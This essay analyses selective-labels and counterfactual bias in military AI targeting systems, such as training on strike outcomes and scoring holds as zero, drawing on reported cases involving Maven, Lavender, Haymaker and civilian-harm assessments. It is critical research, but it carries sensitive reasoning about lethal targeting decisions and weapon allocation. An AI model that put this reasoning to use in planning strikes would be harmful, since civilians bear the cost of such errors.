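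To judge that decision, analysts have to compare plans that begin on the same day, such as "strike now" and "watch for a week, then decide again". If they count only what happens after a strike, they leave out the rockets of 4 March. They also leave out every cell that surrendered or broke up while the force was watching, because nobody bombed those cells afterwards. The delayed strikes that remain in the record will tend to be the cases in which waiting worked badly. The choice of start date matters less for establishing the target's status, because what soldiers find in the rubble on 8 March probably also describes the compound a week earlier, unless the occupants changed.

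When soldiers capture a man alive, they can establish who he is and question him. If he names three other houses, and raids on those houses prevent attacks in another district, an outcome measure that covers only his own cell will miss this benefit. The usual methods for estimating effects assume no interference, which means that the outcome in one case doesn't depend on what anyone did in another. Intelligence breaks this assumption because its value lies largely in its effects on other cases. Analysts could measure attacks across a whole network or district instead, but they would then have far fewer separate cases to learn from.

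Raids can also fail. Suppose a force orders 100 captures and 60 succeed, after which 57 of those 60 cells stay quiet. In the other 40 raids the target escapes or dies in the fighting, and 23 of the cells stay quiet. Cells therefore stay quiet after 95 percent of successful captures, but after only 80 percent of the captures ordered. A commander controls only the order, just as a judge can set bail but can't ensure that the defendant pays it, so 80 percent is the figure to compare with a strike or with waiting.

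**A strike that destroys the evidence.** Labels can be missing even for targets that the force struck. If a bomb flattens a house and the fire burns everything in it, perhaps nobody will ever establish whether the person inside was a fighter.

Doctors treating cardiac arrest face a similar problem. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, studied 2,497 patients. For 1,429 of them, nobody could observe whether they would have recovered with continued treatment, because doctors had withdrawn or limited life support or something else, such as organ failure, had intervened. If researchers label all these patients as unable to recover, their program will largely learn to predict when doctors give up. Similarly, if a force bombs a house because it suspects the people inside are fighters, then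 labels everyone in the burnt-out house a fighter for that reason, it trains its program on its own suspicions.

Shen and colleagues instead used the judgements of independent experts. Three to five experts reviewed a summary of each uncertain case and chose one of seven ranges for the patient's chance of recovery. Some prediction models that ranked the patients with known outcomes about equally well gave quite different probabilities for the uncertain ones. Bringing the researchers' own model closer to the experts' judgements generally made it less accurate on the known outcomes. The experts may also have been wrong, and the researchers don't treat their answers as the truth.

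An armed force could copy the method by giving the pre-strike file to analysts who had no part in the decision. It could sometimes check their guesses about status later, for example if a prisoner named the dead, but it could never check their guesses about what would have happened if it had not struck that house.

**An imminent attack.** A crew is loading a launcher aimed at a town and will fire within two minutes. If commanders always strike in this situation, the record contains no holds from which to estimate Y(wait). That hardly matters here, and the case is close to the umbrella story, because anyone who knows what the launcher is and what its crew is doing also knows roughly what would happen if they waited. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* cites a related mathematical result that prediction alone is enough to guide an intervention if, and only if,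 some action improves the outcome for every case, whatever its circumstances.

This reasoning applies only to the next two minutes. It doesn't show how the strike will affect attacks over the following 90 days, and it fails if analysts use the word "imminent" too loosely. If a crew might fire at some point this week, the force has time to keep watching, attempt a capture or jam the radios, so it again needs evidence about what each option would achieve.

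### Which outcome, and for how long

The example of 100 strikes could have used a window other than 90 days. Suppose the men who died were their cells' bomb-makers, that a cell needs some weeks to replace one, and that angry relatives join up over the following year. The figures might then look like this.

| Time since the decision | Cells still quiet after a strike | Cells still quiet if the force had waited | Difference |
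|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 96 | 85 | +11 |
| 90 days | 70 | 65 | +5 |
| 1 year | 35 | 42 | −7 |

The strikes would appear to have worked well if an engineer scored them after a week, but to have backfired if the engineer waited a year, even with correct arithmetic both times. A short window is tempting because it provides labels quickly. A long one delays training and allows more time for other events, such as a ceasefire or a second strike on the same cell, to affect the result. I would still distrust any claim about a strike's effect that was supported only by a one-week figure.

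 A claim about effect should therefore come with its window, and preferably with results for several.

Someone also has to choose which outcome to measure. A quiet 90 days is a stand-in for security, much as a hospital's readmissions are a stand-in for its quality of care. Under this measure, a single mortar round counts the same as a bombing that kills 40 people. Suppose the 30 struck cells that attacked killed 90 people, and the 35 that would have attacked after a hold would have killed 70. The strikes would then have reduced the number of cells that attacked but increased the number of deaths. A count of enemy attacks also omits any bystanders the strikes killed, and a count for one district omits a cell that moved to the next district and kept attacking.

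The absence of later attacks is an especially poor way to tell whether a strike hit a civilian by mistake. If a force bombs a shopkeeper who belonged to no cell, he has no cell to carry out an attack afterwards, so the strike looks like a success. Among the 1,000 nominations, 40 of the 400 people struck were civilians. Those 40 strikes could look like the force's most successful if they were judged only by whether an attack followed.

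## What existing systems learn from, and how strike results are recorded

Nobody has publicly shown that any targeting system learns from strike outcomes alone. The systems that journalists and researchers have described learn from tagged video, files on known fighters, ordinary text and other material, most of which would exist without any strikes. This weakens the simplest version of the concern about selective labels. But strikes can still influence which cases enter the data, and a system's owners may judge it by its strikes regardless of how it was trained.

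There is little public evidence about what existing systems learn from. Nadibaidze and colleagues, whose review covers developments up to September 2024, often found it hard to pinpoint which technologies a system contained. They add that people without privileged access struggle to establish what part such software played in any particular use of force. Armed forces may well train systems on strike results in secret.

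### Tagged footage from Somalia

Maven's image-recognition models learn from pictures in which people have marked the objects. The first models trained on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia, according to Shabibi's summary of Katrina Manson's book on the project. The US military introduced Maven in Somalia, Iraq and Syria in December 2017. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than the better-known American wars.

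Past strikes affect a tag such as "lorry" only by influencing which lorries drones film. Drones tend to fly where commanders already suspect something, and by 2017 the United States had been carrying out raids and drone strikes in Somalia for over a decade. But thousands of hours of footage almost certainly include many places that US forces watched and left alone, so the footage covers much more than a record of strikes would.

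Tags that describe a person's status are harder to get right. Shabibi writes that Maven enabled the military to recognise enemy personnel as well as vehicles. A camera can show a man and perhaps his rifle, but not which side he is on, so an annotator who tags him as an enemy needs another source, such as an informant, an intercepted call or the report on a later strike. Of these, only the strike report would bring selective labels into the training data. Without a list of the tags and their sources, outsiders can't tell whether strike reports were used.

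Just Security's *A Feasible Precaution Ignored* suggests a stronger link. It says that the Pentagon designed Maven to deal with car bombs, that such systems could search video for behaviour resembling past car bomb attacks, and that much battlefield data consists of combat and lawful targets. If so, the training data contain many examples of fighting and few of aid convoys. However, the article is a commentary arguing for new tests, and it says only that protective emblems such as the red cross "appear to be absent" from the training sets. Data on past car bombs would also come from enemy attacks, which happened whether or not US forces chose to strike.

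Poor accuracy isn't proof of selective labels either. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), an investigation by a group that records civilian harm in war, reports that snow, dense foliage and decoys hinder Maven, and that the system's accuracy can fall below 30 percent in desert terrain such as western Iraq. A model can fail this way simply because the new landscape looks different from its training images.

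People using Maven may be producing another kind of label. Airwars quotes Vice Admiral Whitworth describing its thousand decisions an hour as "choosing and dismissing targets on the battlefield". If the software stores the dismissals, it has a record of which nominations people rejected, but not of what was actually at those locations. It is unknown whether engineers retrain the models on these choices.

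### Lavender and the profiles of known operatives

Lavender, an Israeli system, identified as many as 37,000 people in Gaza as potential targets because of their apparent links to Hamas. One intelligence source quoted by Airwars said he spent 20 seconds on each target and contributed nothing "apart from being a stamp of approval".

Most of what is publicly known about Lavender's training comes from Yuval Abraham's April 2024 investigation for the Israeli magazine +972, which relied on six unnamed intelligence officers. They said the Israeli army gave the program information about known operatives of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The program learned which characteristics these men shared, looked for them across Gaza's population, and gave each person a score from 1 to 100.

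The label here is membership, a status that an intelligence service can establish without killing anyone. Past strikes could still affect the training data, because a man may be "known" either from a captured list of names or because Hamas publicly mourned him after a strike killed him. Abraham's sources don't say how many profiles had each origin. In either case, the profiles would cover only members whom Israeli intelligence had already noticed, and would include few careful members who avoided phones.

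Some of the labels may have been wrong from the start. One of Abraham's sources, who had worked with the team that trained Lavender, complained that the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers. A program trained on those labels will identify other civil defence workers as operatives.

About two weeks into the war, according to Abraham, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had picked and found that about 90 percent were linked to Hamas. The army then allowed officers to adopt Lavender's lists much more freely. If the check happened as described, staff sampled from everyone Lavender had picked, not only from those the army went on to bomb, so the decision to strike did not bias the sample.

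An error rate of 10 percent was still alarming, because across 37,000 people it would mean 3,700 mistakes. If the sample contained 300 names, chance alone would leave a range of roughly 2,400 to 5,000. The staff presumably judged each name from intelligence files. If those files contained the same misleading phone records that the program had used, the staff would have made the same errors, and a larger sample wouldn't have solved this problem. The check also didn't cover people whom Lavender had not flagged, so it couldn't measure recall.

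The Israeli army disputes Abraham's account. It said that it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is one, and it described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. A database could still supply the scores that Abraham's sources describe, but no published document shows whether this one does. His account is detailed and comes from several people who said they had used the system, but they are anonymous and the program is secret. No method has been published for the 90 percent figure.

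### Approved targets, filmed hits and ordinary text

Fire Factory, another Israeli system, starts later in the process. Bloomberg reported in 2023 that it used data about targets the army had already approved to calculate munition loads, assign targets to aircraft and drones, and propose a schedule. A compound that a lawyer or commander had rejected would not be in the data, but a program that only assigns bombs to aircraft doesn't need it. The omission would become serious if someone used the same data to learn which new places deserve approval, because every example would be an approved target. Press accounts don't establish that anyone did this, or how much of Fire Factory learns from data and how much follows fixed rules.

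Ukraine comes closest to having a large collection of strike results. Reuters reported in December 2024 that one Ukrainian system had gathered two million hours of drone video since 2022, which its founder offered as material for training AI. Continuous video of the front includes many vehicles that nobody hit, so it resembles Maven's Somali footage more than a record of strikes. US forces also gave Ukrainians a basic version of Maven to help them find Russian vehicles, people and buildings, and an American commander called the war "our laboratory", according to Airwars.

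Ukraine also runs a points scheme that depends much more directly on strikes. Drone units upload video of their hits, officials verify it, and the units spend the points they earn on new equipment. Captures earn points too, and the BBC reported in 2025 that taking a Russian soldier alive with the help of a drone was worth about ten times as much as killing one, because prisoners are useful for exchanges. The scheme therefore records the results of strikes and captures, but a crew that follows a man for an hour, decides he is a farmer and flies home has no hit to upload and earns nothing. If engineers trained a program on the verified clips alone, its training data would include successful attacks and some captures, but hardly any correct decisions to wait. It is unclear from public accounts how far engineers use the clips this way.

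Language models learn by predicting the next word in vast collections of writing, most of it unrelated to targeting. Airwars reports that the Maven Smart System used one such model, Anthropic's Claude, during the 2026 campaign in Iran. Strikes affect a language model's training only through what people have written about them, and nobody has measured whether news reports and histories cover bombing more than restraint. Selective records could have a stronger influence after training. If an officer gives the model a folder of past strikes and asks which of today's nominations resemble the successful ones, its answer will rely on records of only the strikes taken, even though it never trained on them. Developers don't publish complete lists of their training texts, nor do armed forces release the files they supply to the models.

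### How a strike result becomes a label

Owners who test a system against strike results depend on a chain of human judgements. A camera films the strike, an analyst interprets the footage, an officer fills in a form, and someone later codes the result as 1 or 0.

Leaked US documents from Operation Haymaker, a campaign against al-Qaeda and the Taliban in north-eastern Afghanistan, show how much the recorded result of a strike depends on the form used to record it. The Intercept's *Manhunting in the Hindu Kush* published them with comments from the intelligence source who supplied them. Each mission targeted one person to kill or capture, and the force counted that person as a "jackpot" if it succeeded. It recorded others who died as EKIA, or "enemy killed in action". One table covers five months of 2012.

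| | Raids | Airstrikes |
|---|---|---|
| Missions | 27 | 27 |
| People captured | 61 | None listed |
| People killed | 2 | 155 |
| Jackpots | 13 | 19 |
| Success rate in the documents (jackpots divided by missions) | 48% | 70% |
| Jackpots as a share of people killed or captured | 21% | 12% |

The last row is calculated from the others and assumes that the 155 dead include the 19 jackpots, which the documents don't make clear. If the jackpots are extra, the airstrike figure falls to 11 percent. Over the longer period from January 2012 to February 2013, airstrikes killed 219 people and produced 35 jackpots, or 16 percent on the same assumption.

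An engineer could therefore calculate three very different values for the precision of the same 27 airstrikes. Counting missions gives 70 percent, the share that killed their intended target. Counting people gives about 12 percent, the share of the dead who were intended targets. That is too low as a measure of the share who were fighters, since some of the others probably were too. Counting everyone whom the force labelled an enemy gives 100 percent, because all 155 dead carried that label. This would be the right measure if the labels were reliable.

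The source gave a reason to doubt them. He told The Intercept that unless evidence showed that a dead person was not a man of military age, or was one but not an unlawful combatant, "They label them EKIA." This claim comes from one unnamed person, and the US special operations command in Afghanistan declined to comment because the campaign was still classified. The documents support him only in part. They show that the label covered all the dead, but they don't show what investigators knew about each person.

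A default like this turns a missing label into a wrong one, which is harder to find. In the invented list of 1,000 nominations, the force struck 400 people, of whom 360 were fighters and 40 were civilians. If nobody could identify 100 of the dead, 70 of them fighters and 30 civilians, an accurate record would show 290 fighters, 10 civilians and 100 unknowns. A reader could work out that the share of fighters among the dead is between 72.5 percent, if the unknowns were all civilians, and 97.5 percent, if they were all fighters. That range includes the true figure of 90 percent.

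If the force labels all 100 unknowns as enemies, the record shows 390 fighters out of 400, with nothing to mark those 100 labels as uncertain. A program trained on this record would estimate the share of fighters at 97.5 percent, when the true share across all 1,000 nominations is 54 percent. Leaving out the held nominations accounts for 36 points of the error, and labeling the unknowns as enemies adds the other 7.5.

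Even a jackpot can be uncertain. In October 2012 US Central Command asked for approval to kill Qari Munib, whom it described as a Taliban subcommander, and rated its confidence between nine and ten out of ten. Days later a drone crew matched a man at a compound to an intercepted signal and fired. The strike summary recorded the dead man as an enemy killed while confirmation that he was Munib was still pending. Five days after the strike, NATO announced that Afghan and coalition troops had killed Munib in an operation the day before. The Intercept couldn't establish whether NATO had misdescribed the drone strike or the drone had killed somebody else.

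Sometimes the recorded success is that a phone was disabled. According to The Intercept's glossary of the documents, operators said "touchdown" when a strike or raid put a target's phone out of action. The source said that intelligence staff sometimes found out months later that the phone they had been tracking belonged to the target's mother. If the only evidence of a hit is that the phone went silent, the label will be the same whoever was carrying it.

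A strike can also make a false label true. Haji Matin was a timber trader in the Korengal Valley whom a business rival falsely accused of being a militant. US forces bombed his home and killed several of his relatives, and he then became a formidable insurgent leader. A file that listed him as an insurgent without recording when he became one would make the bombing look correctly targeted.

Raids usually leave better evidence, since 61 prisoners can give information about each other as well as themselves. According to The Intercept, a 2013 Pentagon study concluded that "Kill operations significantly reduce the intelligence available". It found that special operations in the Horn of Africa ended in capture only a quarter of the time. Airstrikes and raids may have had different kinds of targets, so the Haymaker figures can't show that raids would have worked in the places that were bombed.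 But they suggest that a force that moves from raids to airstrikes will know less about whom it has killed.

None of these labels measures a strike's effect. In its slides on Haymaker, the military called the loss of key al-Qaeda members in the region "marginal" and said that airstrikes had killed about one al-Qaeda target a year, a rate that allowed the group to recover easily. A program could learn to produce jackpots like these perfectly and still make little difference to al-Qaeda.

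### Two accounts of a strike in Kabul

On 29 August 2021, three days after a suicide bombing at Kabul's airport, a US drone destroyed a car in the city. Central Command announced it had removed an imminent threat from Islamic State. It said significant secondary explosions indicated a substantial amount of explosives in the car. On 1 September General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called the strike "righteous".

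On 17 September the military withdrew this account and admitted a mistake. The driver was an aid worker, and the strike had killed him and nine other civilians, seven of them children. Just Security recounts that the supposed explosives he had loaded into the car were water jugs. Officials came to think a gas tank had probably caused the second blast.

A battle damage assessment would normally count secondary explosions as proof that a strike had hit the right target. For 19 days, an engineer using the official record of this strike would have confidently labeled it positive, with a physical reason for doing so. An inspector general later cited confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes. People who expect a bomb in a car will naturally take a second blast to be that bomb. If the same people or their colleagues write the assessment, the label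 isn't an independent test of the decision.

The correction depended on where the strike took place. Reporters in Kabul could visit the street, talk to the driver's colleagues and find footage of him filling containers with water. They could rarely do this in the valleys where Haymaker's aircraft operated. Wrong labels are therefore likely to last longest in remote areas, and an engineer who assumes that uncorrected records are correct will overestimate how accurate the strikes there were.

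### The standard of proof in Somalia

The United States judges reports of civilian harm by whether its operations "more likely than not" caused the harm. Assessors consult surveillance video, planning records, news reports and information from charities, and may interview witnesses. The *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* (2026), from the Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense), describes the standard as the best understanding available at the time, because wartime information is often incomplete.

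The official count of civilian deaths from a strike can change years later, as it did for a US strike near El Burr, Somalia, on 1 April 2018. An internal assessment that month found credible evidence that the strike had killed two civilians, but nobody passed the finding to the headquarters of US Africa Command (AFRICOM). In March 2019 AFRICOM claimed that more than 100 strikes in Somalia since 2017 had killed no civilians, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFRICOM Pushes Back Against Claims of Civilian Casualties*. It learned of the finding at the end of that month, The Washington Times (2019) reported, and then acknowledged the two deaths. In 2025, after civil society groups supplied more information, AFRICOM re-examined the video, held further interviews and concluded that the strike had also killed a teenage boy. An engineer using the official count would have recorded zero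 civilian deaths in early 2019, two later that year and three in 2025.

The Jamaame case has no such answer yet. US forces confirm that they carried out strikes around this southern Somali town on 14 and 15 November 2025, while Somali forces were fighting the Islamist group al-Shabaab nearby. The Guardian (2026) describes a series of explosions shortly after 9 a.m. on the 15th. Airwars lists at least 21 people reported killed, including several children. Some of its sources blame US aircraft, while others blame Somali commandos or clan militias. One man who lost his wife and baby said he saw both mortar fire and about six bombs falling from the sky.

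AFRICOM completed its assessment and said the evidence did not reach the required standard, according to UA.News' *AFRICOM did not link civilian deaths near Jamaame to US strikes*, which summarises Al Jazeera's reporting. AFRICOM didn't specify whether it had interviewed relatives, hospital staff or other witnesses. A monitoring network led by the UN refugee agency counted 12 civilian deaths in the area from 16 to 18 November, but its figures combine airstrikes with ground fighting and can't show who was responsible for each death.

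People may have died despite AFRICOM's finding. To attribute harm to a US strike, an assessor has to believe that people were killed, that they were civilians, and that an American weapon killed them. Suppose, purely for illustration, that she puts the first at 90 percent, the second at 90 percent if the first is true, and the third at 60 percent if both are true. The probability of all three is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.6, or about 49 percent, so the case fails even though she considers each part more likely than not. If ten cases like this failed, the record would show no civilian harm from any of the strikes, though by her estimates about five of them had killed civilians.

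In a note, AFRICOM's *U.S. Africa Command Civilian Casualty Assessment Report; 3rd Quarter, 2022* explains that an "unsubstantiated" report is one for which there was too little information, and that the command can reassess it if more arrives. In machine learning terms, that is a missing label. If someone building a dataset enters "unsubstantiated" as "no civilians killed" and the strike did kill some, the label is wrong. Recording the assessor's 49 percent would keep the doubt that a yes-or-no answer omits.

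How thoroughly assessors investigate affects the recorded result as much as the threshold does. AFRICOM dismissed another Somali case, from August 2018, and The Intercept (2019) found no sign that the dismissal was based on interviews or a genuine inquiry. Amnesty International had spoken to witnesses, and a local official had confirmed to it that three civilians died. AFRICOM's *Civilian Harm Report* says such disagreements arise because its reviews use classified intelligence that outside groups can't see. Both sides may be right, since a drone's video and a hospital's records contain different facts, and a good label would need both.

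Assessors can meet the standard without going to the site. The Pentagon attributed 153 civilian deaths in 2025 to US operations, all from three strikes in Yemen, although the units involved neither visited the sites nor interviewed witnesses. Singh and Ali (2026) report that its figure for 2024 was two. Almost all of the increase therefore depends on how assessors classified three strikes, and Central Command was still examining 15 other incidents in Yemen in February 2026. A program can learn very little about avoiding civilian deaths from three examples, two of which involved 68 and 80 deaths. It would learn least about strikes that kill one or two people whom nobody counts, which are a much more common error, judging by Somalia.

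### A civilian death in Iraq

On the night of 2 February 2024, US aircraft struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria after a drone attack killed three Americans in Jordan. Schuyler Moore, Central Command's chief technology officer, said that month that Maven's algorithms had helped identify the targets. One strike hit a parked car in Iraq and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student standing a few metres away. The Pentagon later accepted that it had killed one civilian in these strikes, and sent his family a condolence letter dated January 2025. Airwars and The Independent, which identified him, believe this may be the first time the US military has accepted killing a civilian in an AI-assisted strike.

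The military has acknowledged the death, but not that AI was involved. A spokesperson first told the investigators that there was no indication of AI at any point in the targeting process, then said that the military had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes Moore had described.

The outcome apparently has the right label, but nobody can connect it to the software. Engineers testing Maven against its results couldn't tell whether to count this death against it. The gap may be general, since Airwars has read hundreds of US civilian harm assessments and says that none so far has examined the technology used to select the target. Whitworth's agency, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, created a standard notice to mark intelligence products generated by AI, but it would help here only if it stayed with the nomination through to the strike file.

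The US military accepts that al-Rawi was a civilian but can't say whether software helped to choose the target. In an earlier strike, the software's role is known but the status of the men hit is disputed. Shabibi recounts from Manson's book that during the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Barisha, Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. The attack killed two men and blew off the arm of a third. The survivor said the men were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim of civilian harm and never released the results of a second review.

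## When missing outcomes push recommendations toward striking

It is natural to suspect that a program that has seen only strikes will favour striking. The suspicion rests on an argument with five steps:

1. An armed force records outcomes only after it strikes.
2. The targets it held differ from the ones it struck in ways that nobody wrote down, so a program trained on the strikes overrates them.
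3. A program that recommends actions has to compare them, but it has no estimate of what a hold would achieve.
4. Its designers enter zero for the hold, or leave that option out, so any strike with a positive estimate wins.
5. Commanders accept some of the recommendations, and those strikes become new training data.

Every step has exceptions, and some of them reverse the conclusion.

### One recorded action per case

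Military files show only what happened after the action that was taken. Ruzbahani (2026), in *Gather or Act?*, describes the same gap in industrial plants, where incident logs record one action per situation, so engineers can't learn from them what a different repair would have done.

Step 1 is too strong as a claim about targeting, though. Raids leave reports, some holds end in a later strike, and the systems that journalists have described learn mostly from other material, such as tagged video. There is no public evidence of a fielded system for which all five steps are true. The argument is about a possible program that learns what to recommend from the results of strikes. It gets weaker as a force follows up more of its holds.

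### How far the program overrates held targets

Step 2 is the error from the example of the 1,000 look-alike nominations, where the program learned a rate of 90 percent but the true rate was 54 percent. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (Rambachan and Roth, 2019) describes the same error in programs that learn from police searches who is likely to be carrying contraband. The error arises because officers search people whose behaviour looks suspicious, and the data don't record that behaviour.

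The size of the error depends on how selective the force was. Suppose those nominations came from a northern district, where careful analysts struck 400 people, 360 of them fighters. A southern district also has 1,000 look-alike nominations, 540 of them fighters, but the force there is quicker to shoot and strikes 800 people, 500 of them fighters. A program trained on the strikes would estimate a 90 percent chance that a person nominated in the north is a fighter, and a 62.5 percent chance in the south. It would therefore recommend strikes more readily in the north, where the force had been more careful.

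Rambachan and Roth call this bias reversal. They tested it on New York's stop-and-frisk records from 2008 to 2013, which include over 350,000 searches. They left the officers' stated reasons out of the program's data, then discarded some searches to simulate police forces with different degrees of bias against African Americans. The more biased the simulated police were, the fewer African Americans the program placed in the riskier half of the population.

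The reversal depends on accurate search results. If the force in the south also records every unidentified body as an enemy, as US forces reportedly did in Afghanistan, the southern rate could rise from 62.5 percent to nearly 100, and the reversal would disappear. So careless shooting makes the program less likely to recommend strikes only if the force honestly records whom it shot.

### Ranking strikes and deciding whether to strike

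*AI Decision Support Systems*, by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, describes military software that recommends targets or ranks courses of action for commanders. Step 3 applies mainly to software that ranks courses of action. A program that only estimates whether a man is a fighter leaves the commander to compare a strike with the alternatives.

Strike records can be good for ranking targets. If the program overrates every target by about the same amount, their order doesn't change. A force with 10 bombs and 50 approved targets might get useful advice about which ones to strike.

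Ranking targets by what followed past strikes can give a different result from ranking them by what the strikes achieved. Suppose cells like A stay quiet 80 percent of the time after a strike and 78 percent if the force waits, while cells like B stay quiet 60 percent of the time after a strike and 30 percent if it waits. A system that learns only from strike records would rank A above B, though a strike raises the chance of quiet by two percentage points for A and 30 for B.

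The strike records also can't show how far down the list the force should go. At some point waiting becomes better than striking, and the program can't locate that point without a value for waiting. Someone has to supply that value, if only by choosing a cutoff. Any tilt toward striking therefore depends on the value the designers give to waiting, not on strike-only data alone.

### Zero, or no such option

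Military planners have long used formulas to match weapons to targets, and Norkin (2026), in *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection*, sets out the standard one. With a single type of weapon, the planner chooses the numbers x that make this sum as large as possible:

sum over all targets of a × [1 − (1 − p)^x].

Here a is the value of a target, p is the chance that one weapon hits it, and x is the number of weapons sent at it. A target left alone has x = 0 and adds nothing to the sum. If a target is worth 10 points and each weapon has a 50 percent chance of hitting it, the first weapon adds 5 points, the second adds 2.5 and the third adds 1.25. Each extra weapon increases the sum, so holding one back never improves it.

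Norkin also describes a version that subtracts the cost of the weapons. If a bomb costs 2 points, the planner sends two bombs at this target instead of three, and doesn't strike a target worth only 3 points, since one bomb would gain 1.5. Holding can now score higher than striking, but only because of the cost of the bombs. The calculation still leaves out what would happen at the target if the force waited.

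Scoring an unhit target as zero is equivalent to counting it as a loss of its full value. Norkin points out that maximising the value of the targets hit gives the same plan as minimising the value of those left unhit, because the two values always add up to the same total. If a target's value stands for the harm it could do, the formula assumes that it will do all of that harm unless someone hits it. That is reasonable for a missile flying toward a power station, and Norkin's subject is the defence of infrastructure. But when the target is a house that may contain rockets, the formula still counts the full possible harm every time the force waits.

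Some formulas leave out the option to hold fire. *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making* (2025) requires every interceptor to take exactly one target. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Weapons to Targets Assignment in a Hypersonic strike* (2023) assigns each weapon to a target and counts only the value of what the weapons destroy. These are research models whose designers chose the values, so they don't show what fielded software does. The omission may do little harm if people decide to fire before the program runs, but it would do more if a force used the same formula while still deciding whether to fire.

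Scoring a decision to hold fire as zero can also be sound. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* models a lender who earns 1 − c on a good loan, −c on a bad loan, and zero on a rejection. The paper calls the true cost of rejection "unknowable" but notes that if it is the same for everyone, the lender can set it to zero without changing any decision. Suppose a force copies these scores with c = 0.9, so that a strike on a fighter scores +0.1 and a strike on a civilian scores −0.9. The harm is then nine times the gain, and Manski's formula again gives a cutoff of 90 percent.

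Scoring a hold as zero favors striking when a strike can't score below zero. Neither a count of enemies killed nor the percentage of cells that stay quiet can be negative, so on these scales a strike with any chance of a positive score always ranks above a hold.

Suppose a program estimates a 70 percent chance that a cell will stay quiet after a strike, while the true chance if the force waited is 75 percent. The recommendation then depends on what the designers entered for waiting.

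| What the designers enter for holding | Score for holding | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| No such option | None | Strike |
| Zero | 0% | Strike |
| The average result of past strikes, say 68% | 68% | Strike |
| The result at similar places that the force watched and left alone | 75%, if the comparison is fair | Hold |
| An assumption that waiting is always safe | 100% | Hold |

The program has the same strike data in every row. Only the fourth row uses evidence about holding.

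### Counting holds as negatives

Designers can also fill the gap by choosing a label that they can assign to every nomination. They might train the program to predict whether the force struck someone, which the force knows for every nomination. Or they might label people "yes" if the force struck them and found them to be fighters, and label everyone else "no". These choices would teach the program very different rates in the northern and southern districts.

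| What the program learns to predict | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Fighter or civilian, from strikes only | 90% | 62.5% |
| Struck or held, from all nominations | 40% | 80% |
| Struck and found to be a fighter, from all nominations | 36% | 50% |
| *True share of fighters* | 54% | 54% |

The second and third rows reproduce the habits of the people who made the decisions. The program is cautious about northerners because northern analysts were cautious, and it is more willing to strike in the south because the force there was more willing. Rambachan and Roth prove that, in general, a program trained with either of these labels inherits the decision-makers' bias, whereas one trained on completed searches alone reverses it.

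The label in the third row also counts every held person as a civilian, so the program underrates everyone. Military software can lean against striking, as this program does.

Imitating human decisions is attractive because the data are complete. In simulations by De-Arteaga and colleagues for *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021), missing labels did not affect a model that copied human decisions, while every other method did worse. The researchers propose a compromise that fills in missing labels only where experts consistently agree. Under this approach, a force could count a person it did not strike as a civilian only if nearly every analyst would have refused to strike him. If the analysts all shared a mistaken belief, the program would learn it too.

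### Scoring a hold after the truth is known

Designers who try to work out what waiting would have achieved can still undervalue it. Suppose a man has a 60 percent chance of being a fighter. Striking him scores +10 if he is a fighter and −90 if he is a civilian. Leaving him alone scores zero. A day of surveillance subtracts 1 point and shows which he is, after which the force can strike or drop the case.

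If designers score these options after learning who the target was, watching never scores highest. For a fighter, an immediate strike scores 10 and watching first scores 9. For a civilian, dropping the case at once scores 0 and watching scores −1. But the commander doesn't know whether the target is a fighter or a civilian. With a 0.6 probability that he is a fighter, an immediate strike has an expected score of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 90 = −30 and watching has an expected score of 0.6 × 9 − 0.4 × 1 = 5, so watching is the best choice.

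Ruzbahani found this error in a simulated chemical plant. An operator may see that readings have stopped changing but not know whether a network link has failed or an electronic module has frozen. One repair takes about 40 minutes and the other an hour, while tracing the link takes two minutes. Ruzbahani simulated every available action at 9,908 decision points. When the labels came from runs with the true cause held fixed, gathering evidence was labeled the best choice only about 1 percent of the time, because the right repair was almost always among the options.

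Ruzbahani then ran the ambiguous cases under both causes and weighted the results by how probable each cause was at the time. This changed whether the operator should investigate or act in 15 percent of the ambiguous cases, and in 22 percent of them in a set with more high-stakes decisions. Training suffered less than these figures suggest, because a program that learns from many cases with the same evidence already averages over both causes. In the ordinary mix of faults, the two kinds of label produced about equally good decisions. Hindsight does more harm when people use it to judge whether a particular hold was right.

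### When recommendations become data

Step 5 turns a single error into a repeated one through a feedback loop, a cycle in which a system's recommendations shape the data on which it next trains. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes several kinds by what the decision affects. In the kind most relevant here, the decision controls which cases enter the training data. For example, hiring programs learn only about the people firms hired. This loop doesn't exist if engineers add every case to the data, whatever the decision.

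With a decision-support system, the feedback loop depends on a person's decisions. Bruun and Bo (2025), in *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI*, point out that a flawed recommendation causes harm only if somebody acts on it. They give the example of a program designed on the assumption that prepaid phone cards indicate an enemy, when migrant workers also use them heavily. An alert commander could reject every nomination based on that assumption and save those people. But a rejected nomination leads to no strike and therefore no label, so unless someone records why the commander refused, the program will keep nominating migrant workers.

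If commanders act on bad recommendations, the results can correct the program. Suppose commanders trust the program that learned a 90 percent rate of fighters from 400 strikes on people who looked alike on file. They strike the next 1,000 such people without watching any video, and 540 are fighters. The rate the program learns from all 1,400 strikes depends on how many of the mistakes are discovered.

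| Civilians among the 460 killed whom investigators identify | Rate the program learns next |
|---|---|
| All | 64% |
| Half | 81% |
| None, because the force records all the dead as enemies | 97% |

In the top row, the program's estimate moves most of the way toward the true 54 percent, but the strikes kill 460 civilians in the process. In the bottom row, the same killings increase the program's confidence.

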